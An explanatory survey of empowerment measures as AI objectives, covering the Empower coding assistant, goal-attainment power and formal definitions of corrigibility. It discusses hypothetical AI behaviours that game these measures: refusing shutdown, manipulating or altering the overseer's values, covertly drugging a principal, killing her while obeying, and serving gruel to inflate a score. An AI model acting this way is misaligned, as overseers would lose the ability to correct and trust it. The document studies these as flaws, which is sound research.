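A coding assistant that suggests a whole function may make choices that the programmer wanted to make herself. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues proposed a method called Empower that stops the assistant when the next piece of code becomes hard to predict.

Empower needs only finished text. A program cuts a document at a random point and asks a language model how likely the words that actually follow are. It keeps the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to write that much and no more:

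```
i* = the largest i for which −log₂ P(next i tokens | text so far) < η
```

A token is a word or part of a word. The threshold for the tokens' combined probability is 2^(−η). Suppose that the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, each given the ones before it. Their combined probability falls from 0.95 to 0.86, then 0.77, then 0.23. If η is 0.32, the threshold is 0.80, so the training example contains two tokens. If η is 1, the threshold is 0.5, so the example contains three tokens and the assistant would leave the fourth to the programmer.

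The uncertainty about a person's next words is an upper bound on effective empowerment, because those words cannot carry more information about the future than that. If a language model can predict them almost perfectly, she gains almost no influence by writing them herself, and the assistant may as well write them. Empower estimates this uncertainty from the single continuation that appears in the document.

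Words can be hard to predict without being important. A programmer may not care whether a variable is called "total" or "result", yet Empower would tend to stop there. It might also fill in the usual comparison sign in a program whose author meant something unusual. The method identifies decisions by where a model of behaviour is unsure what comes next, whether or not that model also counts as a model of preferences.

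For training data, Ellis and colleagues used 4,138 competitive programming questions, each with one attempted solution written by a language model rather than a person. The model that judged how predictable the code was did not see the question.

### Programmers, simulated and real

Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants with language models playing the programmer. Each simulated programmer wrote up to ten tokens at a time and accepted or rejected a suggestion from the assistant between turns. The table gives the percentage of 554 programming problems that the simulated programmers solved. SFT-20 is an assistant trained to write the next 20 tokens, whatever they are. The last column gives the better of two untrained assistants, one limited to ten tokens per suggestion and one with no limit.

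| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | SFT-20 | Best untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% |

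Empower did best in every row. Ellis and colleagues report an average improvement of 192% over a baseline trained by ordinary imitation. This is close to the improvement in the first row alone, where 28.2% is 191% more than 9.7%. The average improvement over SFT-20 across all six rows is about 107%. SFT-20 was also a weak baseline, since in the first three rows the programmer did better with an assistant that had no extra training than with SFT-20. Empower's gain over the untrained assistants in the second row is only two percentage points, about the size of the standard error.

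Ellis and colleagues did not report how many problems the simulated programmers solved alone. These programmers were much larger models than their assistants, so some of the assistants' suggestions may have made the programs worse. If so, Empower's advantage could come partly from interfering less.

Eighteen programmers took part in the test with people. Each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for up to 25 minutes and then with each of two assistants for up to 15 minutes. The order of the assistants was random, and the programmers didn't know which was which. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

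Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more (p = 0.015). The p-value is from a one-sided test, which counts only results in Empower's favour; a two-sided test would give about 0.03. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily happen by chance. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, a 31% relative increase. Empower also made 38% fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* keeps the 78% and the 31% but omits the 38% and the 192%.

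The simulated programmers accepted between 32% and 67% of Empower's suggestions, probably because they were instructed to accept anything useful that did not introduce a bug. Real people accepted fewer than one in ten suggestions from either assistant. They also accepted fewer in total from Empower, about 17 per person compared with 21 from the other assistant, because Empower made fewer suggestions.

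People clearly preferred the Empower assistant, but the reason is less clear. Its suggestions were less frequent and about half as long as the other assistant's, so people might have liked an assistant that was simply brief just as much. The threshold was also too loose to limit training examples to obvious completions. Ellis and colleagues set η to 4 for this study, after people liked that setting in a pilot, so a training example could include any continuation with more than a one in 16 chance of being right.

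The order of the tasks may also have helped, because everyone had already worked on the same problem alone before trying either assistant, so most of them probably knew what they wanted to write. An assistant that finishes predictable lines is more useful to someone who knows what to write than to someone who is stuck. Ellis and colleagues did not report whether people solved the problem more often or more quickly with Empower, which would have been closer to a test of what it enabled them to do.

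## How can power be measured for people who make mistakes?

Suppose an assistant gives a person a control panel for the whole world. Each of its million buttons reliably produces a different result, so her empowerment is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. But she can't work out what the buttons do, and almost any button she presses will do something she doesn't want. People have raised this case as an objection in online discussions of empowerment as an aim for AI, because the person has a high score but very little real power.

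The score is the same whether or not she can find the button she wants. Effective empowerment, the measure that Myers and colleagues use, doesn't fix this. If she presses buttons at random, her actions still carry about 20 bits of information, because anyone who sees the result can tell which button she pressed.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed a different kind of measure, which they revised in their 2026 paper. It scores how well a person would attain each of many possible goals, given how she really behaves, mistakes included. The measure is called goal-attainment power here to distinguish it from empowerment.

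### From one goal to many

A goal in this theory is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the person is in room B. The robot needs a goal-conditioned behaviour model, which predicts what she would do if she had that goal. Her capability for a goal g in a state s is then

```
C(s, g) = 1                   if g already holds in s
C(s, g) = 0                   if the situation has ended without g
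C(s, g) = γ · E[ C(s′, g) ]   otherwise
```

Here s′ is the next state, and E is the average over what might happen when she pursues g. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so capability is the probability that she attains the goal, reduced a little for every step it takes. If the model predicts that she would reach room B in two steps with probability 0.9, and would otherwise never reach it, then at γ = 0.99 her capability is 0.99² × 0.9, or about 0.88.

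Her power combines her capabilities for all the goals on the robot's list:

```
I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,   summed over all possible goals g
```

The exponent ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2.

A person who chooses between two doors that always work, but takes the wrong one 10% of the time, has 1 bit of empowerment, because empowerment doesn't depend on her mistakes. With ζ = 2 and no discount, her goal-attainment power is log₂(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 0.70 bits. A person who never makes mistakes, but whose doors lead to the wrong room 10% of the time, has the same goal-attainment power because she ends up in the wrong room equally often.

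The measure of a person's power depends on how the robot models her mistakes. In the 2025 paper, the person sometimes acts out of habit, which includes following social norms. The rest of the time she is Boltzmann-rational, meaning she favours better actions to a degree set by β, as in Myers and colleagues' theorem. Since β can vary with the situation, the robot has a reason to create situations where people think more clearly.

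### Where the formulas come from

Heitzig and Potham start from axioms, conditions that they think any measure of power should satisfy. A person's capability to attain a goal must depend only on how likely each course of events is when she pursues it. Her capability must be 0 exactly when she has no chance of attaining the goal, 1 when she has already attained it, and less than 1 otherwise. It must depend only on her possible capabilities one step later, and must rise when they do. If two situations share a possible outcome, that outcome must not affect which of them is better. More than one formula meets these conditions, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest for pragmatic reasons.

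The axioms for power are more restrictive. Relabelling the goals must not change the score, so every goal on the list counts equally. The score must rise when a person becomes more capable of attaining any goal, and stay the same when the list gains a goal that she can't attain. If she could attain a goal equally well in two situations, that goal must not affect which situation scores higher. Only a sum with one term for each goal, or an increasing function of that sum, satisfies these conditions.

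A further axiom requires power to rise when capability moves from a goal she is less likely to attain to one she is more likely to attain. This rules out simply adding up the capabilities. Suppose she can certainly get into room A but has no chance of getting into room B. Her power is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. If she instead had an even chance of getting into whichever room she wanted, her power at ζ = 2 would be log₂(¼ + ¼), or −1 bit. Her average chance of success is 50% in both cases, but the measure is higher in the first, where she gets nothing if she wants room B, and it is hard to see why that should always count as more power.

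Two more axioms fix the rest of the formula. If every capability shrinks by the same factor, the ranking of situations must not change, so each term must be a power of C. When a person faces two unrelated situations at once, her power must be the sum of her power in each, which requires a logarithm.

The proof of that last step is only approximately right. It multiplies the capabilities for two goals to get the capability for attaining both. But if the discount is 0.99 and both goals are certain to be attained one step from now, the capability for each is 0.99, and so is the capability for both together. Multiplying gives 0.99², or about 0.98. The error is small as long as the discount is close to 1.

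The axioms don't determine ζ either. Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 by symmetry. If a person fully controls which of k goals comes about, her power is log₂ k. If chance alone decides, with each goal equally likely, her power at ζ = 2 is −log₂ k. But Heitzig and Potham also require that at least one possible goal already holds in every state, which makes negative power impossible. They drop this requirement in several of their examples.

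Goal-attainment power counts every goal equally, so the result depends heavily on which goals are on the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an assistant that can let a person either flip seven switches or attain any of four goals unrelated to the switches. Over three steps, her empowerment is 9 bits with the switches and only 3.7 bits with the goals. Goal-attainment power correctly ranks the goals higher, because they give her 2 bits, while the switches don't let her attain anything on the list.

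But suppose the list also included every setting of the switches. She can reach 64 settings in three steps, counting the one she starts with, so she would have 6 bits with the switches and about 2.3 without them. Heitzig and Potham recognise that a list can give too much weight to goals that come in many variations. One of their suggestions is to drop the separate list and treat every possible state, or every possible course of events, as a goal, but then the switch settings would count as goals again.

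### How many options to offer

A robot that maximizes empowerment would offer a person as many options as it could. Heitzig and Potham show that their robot would stop adding options at some point, because a longer menu leads to more mistakes. In their example, each option attains a different goal, and the person is Boltzmann-rational. At β = 3, she is e³ (about 20) times as likely to choose the option she wants as any other given option. With k options, she therefore gets what she wants with probability e³ / (e³ + k − 1). The table shows the results for ζ = 2, ignoring the discount.

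| Options | Chance she gets what she wants | Empowerment | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 1.0 bits | 0.9 bits |
| 4 | 87% | 2.0 bits | 1.6 bits |
| 10 | 69% | 3.3 bits | 2.3 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 4.2 bits | 2.4 bits |
| 50 | 29% | 5.6 bits | 2.1 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 6.6 bits | 1.5 bits |

The best number of options is (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1), which is about 19 here. Going from 19 options to 100 raises her empowerment by 2.4 bits but lowers her goal-attainment power by 0.9 bits, to slightly less than she had with four options. On the million-button panel, she would press the button she wanted about once in 50,000 attempts, and her goal-attainment power would be about −11 bits.

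So the measure does answer the control-panel objection, but the highest-scoring menu is still strangely long. With 19 options, she gets something she didn't want almost half the time. She wouldn't do much better if she were more careful, because the robot would then offer more options. At β = 4, it would offer about 54, and she would still be right only about half the time. For anyone at least this careful, the success rate on the highest-scoring menu is close to (ζ − 1) / ζ. A designer who wanted people to be right 90% of the time would need a ζ of about 10, and the robot would then offer someone with β = 3 only two options.

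The example also assumes that she sees all the options at once and that every wrong option is equally tempting. If she instead chose from two menus of four, one after the other, she could reach 16 different results. Under the same model of her mistakes, this would give her about 3 bits, more than the best single menu. The robot would therefore have a reason to organise her options as well as limit them.

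### Asking for confirmation

If a person might give an order by mistake, a robot can protect her by asking whether she meant it. In Heitzig and Potham's example, she wants the robot to do either A or B, and she says the wrong one 10% of the time. The robot decides in advance how many matching orders it needs. If her orders disagree, she has to start again. Each order takes one step, and the discount factor is 0.99.

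| Orders needed | Chance of the wrong action | Capability for either goal | Power (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.891 | 0.67 bits |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.964 | 0.89 bits |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.958 | 0.88 bits |

The robot does best when it asks for confirmation once, so that she gives two orders. A third order would prevent nearly all the remaining mistakes, but it would take longer and give her another chance to contradict a correct order. The 2025 paper had the robot ask twice because its calculation did not discount the final round of orders. This small correction changed the answer because two orders are only slightly better than three.

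More mistakes don't always lead to more questions. If she were wrong 30% of the time, the robot would ask for three orders before acting, but at 49% it would act on her first order, because asking for more nearly random orders would tell it little and use up time.

The calculation covers only her power at the moment the robot chooses how many orders to require. If the robot also values her later power, it has another reason to wait before doing anything irreversible, since she can still change her mind until it acts. Heitzig and Potham argue that it would eventually obey anyway, because she cannot attain a goal if the robot never carries out the order. A robot that maximized her empowerment would have no reason to ask, because it could distinguish A from B whether or not she had said the one she meant.

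### Making commitments

People can also fail to get what they want because they don't know what a robot will do. In the 2025 paper's main example, a person who wants either task A or task B has two buttons. The robot could do A whichever button she presses. It could secretly plan to do A if she presses the left button and B if she presses the right one. Or it could label the buttons and commit to follow the labels.

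If the robot does A, she is certain of one goal and has no chance of the other, so her power is 0 bits. If it has a secret plan, she can only guess which button to press, so she has an even chance of getting what she wants, and her power at ζ = 2 is −1 bit. If the buttons are labelled, she can have up to 1 bit, so the robot has a reason to commit itself even when it doesn't know which task she wants.

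The robot will do so only if she is likely enough to use the labels correctly. If she presses the right button with probability c, her power is log₂(2c²), which is above zero only when c is more than about 0.71. If she pressed the wrong one 30% of the time, the robot would just do A, although she would get what she wanted 70% of the time if she could choose. If she wanted B, she would never get it. This follows from the preference for reliability, and it seems a serious fault in a measure designed for people who make mistakes.

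The 2025 version of the behaviour model also assumes that, when the person decides what to do, she expects the robot to take the most harmful action it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic. But if the assumption is false, it can lead the robot to misjudge what she is able to do.

The 2026 paper replaces it with a perfectly rational person who thinks the robot might do anything it has not ruled out. If the robot tells her a plan that it would have followed anyway, she can attain each of her goals at least as well as before. This seems right, but the paper also claims that no other commitment would be better. The two buttons are a counterexample if she doesn't know what they do and so presses one at random. Without a commitment, the robot's best plan is to do the same task whichever button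 she presses. Announcing that plan leaves her with 0 bits, while labelling the buttons gives her 1 bit.

When there are more possible goals than buttons, Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot sort the goals into groups and give each group a button. It would start with one randomly chosen goal per group and work out the best plan for each group. It would then move every goal to the group whose plan served it best, and repeat the planning and sorting until the groups stopped changing. The person would press the button that came closest to what she wanted.

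### Why the robot doesn't always take the best action

Any formula for power will leave something out, and the robot's model of the world will contain mistakes. A robot that always took the action with the highest score would tend to pick actions whose scores were too high because of such errors. Heitzig and Potham therefore have it maximize softly. It chooses actions at random, but favours those with better scores:

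```
probability of action a  ∝  2^(β_r · Q(a))
```

Q(a) is a score in bits for the long-term human power that the robot expects after action a. It includes everyone's power, with extra weight for people who have little. The number β_r sets how strongly the robot favours better actions, just as β does for the modelled person. At β_r = 5, the value used in a simulation for the 2025 paper, raising an action's score by one bit makes it 32 (2⁵) times as likely.

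This makes the results about menus and confirmation less definite than they look. With that simulation's settings, a robot that considered only present power would be about 2.4 times as likely to require two orders as to act on the first, but only about 6% more likely to require two than three. Heitzig and Potham therefore say the robot will "likely" choose the best number.

Soft maximization also gives every available action some chance of being chosen, including terrible ones. Heitzig and Potham illustrate this with a robot that opens a series of boxes containing switches. Some switches are useful to people, but others would destroy the world, and later boxes contain more of the destructive ones. The robot predicts that it will sometimes act at random, so it should eventually stop opening boxes. A lower β_r makes it stop sooner, but makes it more likely to open another box by mistake. Heitzig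 and Potham suggest using a low β_r when the robot predicts its own future actions and a higher one when it acts, so that it would be cautious about its mistakes and make fewer of them.

Lowering β_r reduces the harm from trusting a flawed measure but increases the harm from random choices, so the right balance depends on how flawed the measure is. The number of available actions also matters. If 32 actions each score one bit less than the best action, then at β_r = 5 they are together as likely to be chosen as the best one.

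### What the evidence covers

The results about menus, confirmation and commitments are propositions about toy models, each with one person and a few actions. Heitzig and Potham also expect their robot to follow social norms, share useful information and teach people skills, but these are hypotheses they have not formally analysed. They also list possible undesirable behaviours, such as refusing to be switched off or misleading people about one another.

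The 2025 paper includes one small simulation. A locked door in a grid world separates a person from a green square she wants to reach. The robot doesn't know which square she wants to reach and treats every open square as a possible goal. It first learned how a person would behave when pursuing each goal, then learned by trial and error how to increase her power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

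A program can therefore compute the measure in a small world and learn useful behaviour from it. The result doesn't show that the measure works better than empowerment, because unlocking the door also increases the number of squares she can reach. A better test would use a situation where giving the person more options made her less able to get what she wanted.

In simulations by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the two measures often disagreed even about people who make no mistakes. They generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states. In every state, a person had eight actions that led to five possible outcomes with different probabilities, and each outcome was a possible goal. With ζ = 1, the measures agreed on which of two states was better about 79% of the time. The simulations included no assistant, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that either measure is a safe objective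 by itself.

Heitzig and Potham promised a companion paper on estimating their measure in larger worlds and testing the approach empirically. That paper does not seem to have appeared yet, and neither of their existing papers tests the robot with real people.

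## Can corrigibility be defined as protecting the overseer's power?

Heitzig and Potham hope that a robot that protects human power will also let people correct it. Some theorists have gone further and tried to define corrigibility itself in terms of the power of the principal, whom they often call the overseer. Whether this works depends partly on whether the definition has to cover the broad or the narrow sense of the word.

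### Helping with corrections or only accepting them

In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) uses the broad sense of the term. He wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI, fix his mistakes, stay informed about what the AI is doing, make better decisions, and gain resources and keep control of them. An AI that shut down when told to, but kept quiet about a fault in its own design, would fall well short of this.

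*Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024) argues for the narrow sense, in which a corrigible AI is one that does not resist when people change its goals. An AI usually has a reason to resist, because it will probably achieve less of its present goal once it starts pursuing another one. The paper singles out this property because it is hard to express as a ranking of end states. Designers can write properties that are easy to express that way directly into the AI's goal.

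*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a way to get the narrow property without measuring anyone's power. The AI predicts how much reward it would earn if it could block a change to its goal without penalty, and it receives that predicted amount for accepting the change. If it expects 100 points from keeping its current goal, it also gets 100 for accepting the change, so it gains nothing by blocking it. In two grid-world experiments, AI agents learned goals of this kind and behaved as intended. The reward rule does not refer to what the person making the change wants or can do.

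Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised an earlier design that made an AI indifferent to whether anyone pressed its off switch. He thinks indifference to correction is not enough, because such an AI would have no reason to repair a broken switch. If it had a weapon that could kill everyone, it might well use the weapon, since people can interfere with its work in ways other than pressing the switch. Harms concludes that an AI that people can reliably shut down has to care about keeping them in control, which is close to the broad sense.

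Other formal work also requires more of an AI than accepting shutdown. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) starts from the idea that an AI should follow instructions without inappropriately influencing the person who gives them. It defines a version of this for shutdown and proves that this version preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* combines five goals in strict order of priority: deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself.

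Christiano doesn't think an AI needs a precise model of people's preferences to be corrigible in the broad sense. Even a rough model should predict that people want a robot to turn off when they press the off button and don't want it to lie to them. He gave about even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility people can state in advance. Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, is more confident that the concept is simple, but he doubts that an AI trained to satisfy people's short-term preferences would become corrigible automatically. If Harms is right, designers need to define their goal more precisely.

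### Counting the ways a person can change an AI

AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed a measure that uses the mathematics of empowerment. It treats the person as the sender and the AI's future policy as the output signal.

```
policy-modification corrigibility = max I(π_H now ; π_AI later)
```

Here π_H is the person's policy and π_AI is the AI's. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the policies the person can follow, given the current situation and the AI's current policy.

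Suppose a terminal lets the principal replace the AI's policy with any of eight new ones. If the terminal always installs the one she picks, the score is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The score is zero if the AI disables the terminal, or if it manipulates her so thoroughly that she installs the same new policy whatever approach she takes. If the AI overrides her half the time and keeps its old policy, the score is 1.5 bits.

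Turner's measure is stricter than Salge and Polani's human-to-robot empowerment, which rewards a robot for copying a person's movements. A robot with a fixed policy of copying a person would score zero on Turner's measure, because the person has not changed that policy.

The formula needs a list of the policies the principal could follow and a model of how each would change the AI, but not her values or her usual behaviour. Because it omits her values, it shares two weaknesses with empowerment. First, the terminal would still score 3 bits if it swapped the eight policies around and never installed the one she chose, and Turner points out that an AI might do the opposite of what a person specifies. Second, the AI could raise its score by letting her change settings that didn't affect anything she cared about.

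Turner's most extreme example is an AI that kills the principal just before adopting the policy she asked for. The AI scores high on his measure because her choice determined its later policy. Turner says the measure captures only part of corrigibility, and that it would not be safe for a capable AI to maximize it.

The list of policies also depends on assumptions about psychology. Turner says that persuasion needn't lower the score, because a person could presumably ignore it if she tried, while manipulation overrides whatever she would have done. But if almost nobody who hears a certain argument can resist it in practice, whether it lowers the score depends on whether the modeller lists resisting it as something a person could do.

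### Power that a person can spend

An earlier measure that Turner developed with several colleagues, called POWER, does include goals, although not the person's own. It averages over many possible reward functions how well an agent could do from a given state:

```
POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ],   averaged over reward functions R
```

V*(s) is the largest total reward, discounted by γ, that the agent could expect from state s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer affect it. Turner and colleagues used POWER to study why AI agents might seek power, but it can also measure how much power a person has in a given state.

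Suppose a person stands in a corridor with four open doors, each leading to a room and locking behind her. There are four possible reward functions, and each gives her 1 point per step in a different room. Her POWER in the corridor is 1, because she can go straight to the right room whichever reward function applies. Once she enters a room, her POWER falls to ¼, because that room is right for only one of the four reward functions.

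Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that an AI maximizing human POWER would never let people use it. In this example, it would keep her in the corridor rather than let her enter the room she wants. The result depends on whether the score includes the AI's own future behaviour. If the score is calculated as if the AI will stand aside, the AI can shut each door as she reaches it and still get full credit for the rooms she seems able to enter. If the score includes the AI's plan to shut the doors, she has no power in the corridor either.

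Ngo nevertheless suggested that an AI that empowered people would be corrigible if somebody defined power in the right way. He proposed imagining that the person had a different goal and asking how well she would then achieve it:

```
power = average over goals g in G of:  how well she would achieve g if g were her goal
```

G is a distribution of possible goals. If the AI shuts every door she approaches, she never reaches the room she wants, whichever it is, so her power is zero. She always succeeds if it lets her through, so she has power only if she can use it. Ngo expected an AI with this aim to balance letting people pursue their goals against stopping them from destroying their own prospects, with the balance depending on G.

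The definition also addresses a problem with goal inference. An AI that keeps learning about a person's goal may eventually become so sure of it that their objections no longer change what it does. Ngo's AI never rules out a goal, because its score depends on what would happen under all of them.

But it is hard to say what would happen if she wanted something else. Ngo imagines a world in which people value paperclips instead of love. An AI that knew a little about evolution would find such a world absurd, and might conclude that it was in a thought experiment. If the definition instead changes only her goal, without giving a cause, the AI's best plan is to wait for her goal to change suddenly and then pursue the new one as hard as it can. That plan would do well in the imagined cases but might not help her in the real one.

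Ngo thought these problems might be manageable, because treating someone as an agent requires being able to imagine her pursuing a different goal. His proposal was a hypothesis without a finished formula. It mainly requires a goal-conditioned behaviour model, which Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment power also needs.

### Harms's formula for power

Harms's proposal, Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST), is to make corrigibility an AI's only goal, because any other goal might give it a reason to resist correction. The AI would still do useful work when its principal asked, because following her instructions is part of leaving her in control.

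In his definition, a corrigible AI empowers its principal to "freely" fix flaws in the AI and in what it does. The word "freely" is there to rule out an AI that secretly controls her decisions. Harms tried to express this in mathematics, starting with a measure of how much her values affect the world through her actions:

```
power = E[ v(d) ] − E[ v(d′) ]

v, v′ : two sets of values, picked independently from a fixed distribution Q
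a     : what she would do if she had values v
d     : the outcome if she does a but everything else about her reflects v′
a′    : what she would do if she had values v′
d′    : the outcome if she does a′ and everything else about her reflects v′
```

Both terms judge the outcome by the values v, the first when she acts on v and the second when she acts on other values. She has power if acting on v brings better results by that standard.

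The first term uses v′ for everything except her action, to deal with an AI that reads her values from her body language and ignores her instructions. Such an AI might give her exactly what she wanted, but her choices would have no effect. Harms illustrates this with a queen, Alice, whose servants bring her dinner. On a scale from −100 to 100, she values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time.

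If the servants bring what she orders 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15%, she gets pizza with probability 0.645 and each of the others with probability 0.1775. Her dinner is worth an average of 0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 − 0.1775 × 50 = 44.5. If she had ordered according to randomly chosen values, every dish would have been equally likely, so her dinner would have been worth an average of (80 + 10 − 50) / 3 ≈ 13.3. Her power is the difference, about 31.

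| Servants | Average value of her dinner | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Bring what she orders 70% of the time | 44.5 | 31 |
| Always bring what she orders | 70 | 57 |
| Always bring her favourite, whatever she orders | 80 | 0 |

These figures are for one set of values. Harms calculates the overseer's overall power by averaging over all the sets of values in Q, with more weight on simpler ones. Q is fixed and doesn't depend on what she really wants, because otherwise the AI could raise the score by making her values more random.

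### Comparing her with how she would have been

This measure of power gives an AI no reason to leave people's values alone. If the queen would be more powerful with different values, the AI could increase its score by changing them. Harms therefore multiplies two quantities:

```
corrigibility = (her expected power − her expected power if the AI did nothing) × sim
```

The factor sim compares the values she is likely to have, given what the AI does, with those she would be likely to have if it did nothing. It is 1 if they are the same and approaches 0 as they diverge.

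Harms suggests e^(−D) as one version of sim, where D is the KL divergence between the two distributions. If the queen would otherwise be equally likely to favour either of two policies, and a conversation with the AI makes her 90% likely to favour the first, sim is about 0.69, so the AI loses 31% of its score whether it brainwashed her or gave her a good argument. Harms acknowledges this problem and notes that even a talk about the history of philosophy could count against an AI. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that the problem affects the whole approach, because people's goals are not fully settled and nobody has found a principled line between advising people and manipulating them.

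The comparison also penalises an AI for protecting the overseer from manipulation by somebody else, because her values then differ from the ones she would have had if the AI had done nothing. Harms suggests asking only what she would value if the AI did nothing for a moment, which would let the AI build her a fortress if she asked for one.

Multiplying the two quantities causes another problem when an AI reduces the overseer's power. A policy that reduces her power by 10 units scores −10 if it leaves her values unchanged, but −5 if it changes them enough to lower sim to 0.5. A perfect maximizer would choose neither, since doing nothing scores zero. But if a partly trained system compared the two, the score would favor the policy that changes her values.

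In a simple shutdown problem, where the AI acts, then the principal, then the AI again, the formula gives a better result. Even if the AI already knows that she wants it to shut down, it waits for her order, because shutting down early would leave it unable to respond if she had wanted something else. It obeys once she gives the order, but does no useful work before then. In a longer interaction, it might refuse to shut down at all, because the formula treats her future wishes as unknown and the AI could serve her later only if it was still running.

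Harms's formula needs more facts about the principal than Turner's. It requires models of what she would do with each set of values and of how her actions and any other signals she gives affect the world. The factor sim also requires an estimate of her real values, although the measure of power doesn't. Harms admits that an AI using his formula would need at least a rough understanding of human values to avoid disrupting them.

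### What was wrong with the formula

In November 2025, Harms published a much more serious flaw. An AI could get a high score by making the world terrible.

The flaw arises because an AI may be able to tell the two halves of the formula apart. In the first half, the queen's action reflects v and her body language reflects v′, so they usually conflict. In the second half, both reflect v′, so they match. An AI that can read her actions and body language could obey her when they conflict, which keeps the first half high, and do something awful when they match, which makes the second half very low. The formula subtracts the second half, so her measured power goes up. But in real life people's actions and body language usually match, so an AI following this strategy would usually do something awful.

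Suppose the palace kitchen also has a gruel that anybody would rate at −100, whatever their values. The servants bring the queen gruel if she orders the dish her body language shows she prefers, and otherwise bring what she orders. In the first half of the formula, her order matches her body language a third of the time by chance, so the average is ⅔ × 70 − ⅓ × 100, or about 13. In the second half, they match 90% of the time, and the average is about −89. Her measured power is therefore 102, compared with 57 when the servants always obey, even though the real queen gets gruel nine times out of ten and her dinner is worth −92 on average.

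These servants need to know what she wants, because they could not tell from her orders alone when to bring the gruel. In this case, a more accurate preference model makes the AI more dangerous, and the measure of power gives it no reason to avoid having one.

Harms considered two repairs. The first removes the subtraction and scores only the first half, which gives the gruel servants 13 and the obedient ones 70. But if the principal's instructions were unclear, the AI would have a reason to do whatever most possible people would want, and Harms worries that this might include gathering power until she clarified them. The second repair introduces a third set of values so that her action and her other signals come from different values in both halves. It works in this example, giving the gruel servants 38 and the obedient ones 57. But it still rewards an AI for choosing, among results that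 suit her equally well, the ones that people with other values would hate.

He recommends discarding the formula. In 2024, he had already warned that making it central to AI training would be a grave mistake, and that examples of good behaviour would be a safer guide. He is also less confident than he was that small improvements could make a nearly corrigible AI fully corrigible, since a small change in an AI's behaviour may require a large change in the network that produces it. He still thinks corrigibility is a better target than human values, but warns that a corrigible AI is very vulnerable to misuse by its principal.

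### Learning from examples instead

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, set out a research plan for training language models on this idea. They listed reinforcement learning with a formal corrigibility metric as one possible method and cited Harms's formula, five months before he published the flaw. The paper reports no experiments. Its appendix contains a long series of short stories, each labelled for whether the AI behaved corrigibly, which is the kind of material Harms had recommended.

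In one of them, an AI notices that the refrigerator door is open and doesn't know whether its principal left it open on purpose. If it closes the door and she wanted it open, she can still warm the food and waste the electricity later. If it leaves the door open and she had forgotten it, the food may spoil, and she can't undo that. The AI closes the door and tells her, in case she had an urgent reason for leaving it open.

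This is an everyday example of empowerment reasoning. Closing the door leaves her able to have either cold or warm food, while leaving it open may take away one of those options. The AI doesn't have to guess which she prefers, but it still relies on a judgement about which losses matter. If she were timing how quickly the food spoiled, closing the door would ruin the experiment, and warming the food later wouldn't restore the lost measurements.

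Other stories limit how far an AI should take this reasoning. An AI that expects its principal to run out of food could buy groceries on the grounds that hunger would make her worse at correcting it. Potham and Harms label this not corrigible, because the AI should only have suggested a trip to the shop. In another story, the principal gets drunk every Friday, and the AI thinks she would be better able to correct it if she stopped. It could secretly give her a drug that removes the desire to drink, and it expects that she would later be glad. Instead, it suggests that she stop and openly offers her the drug. When she refuses, it accepts her decision.

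The labels in these stories seem sensible, but it isn't obvious that any measure of power would reproduce them. Buying groceries increases what she can do, yet Potham and Harms reject the purchase because the AI acted on her behalf without asking. Their objection is to how she gained the extra options, not to how many she has. A model trained on the stories might learn that distinction, or it might learn a rule that matches the labels only in familiar cases.

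### Can the formula leave out how values lead to actions?

A formula can measure the principal's power without specifying what she wants, but it must include some account of how her wants would affect what she does. In Heitzig and Potham's example of two buttons, a formula based only on what each button does would give the same score whether or not the buttons were labelled, even though without labels she would have to guess which one to press.

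POWER contains no model of her behaviour, but it assumes that she would always take the best action for whatever goal she had, which is a very optimistic account of how values lead to actions. It would therefore treat the labelled and unlabelled buttons as equally useful to her. Turner's corrigibility measure makes no such assumption, so it can't distinguish a terminal that installs the policy she chose from one that always installs a different policy.

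Protecting the overseer's power from manipulation takes still more information. An AI can replace her values while keeping her actions perfectly linked to them, so a formula that forbids this must refer to the values she has now or would have had without the manipulation. Harms's attempt used an estimate of her real values, and neither Turner nor Ngo offered a way to avoid needing such an estimate.

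## What must each method know about the person, and do preferences come back in?

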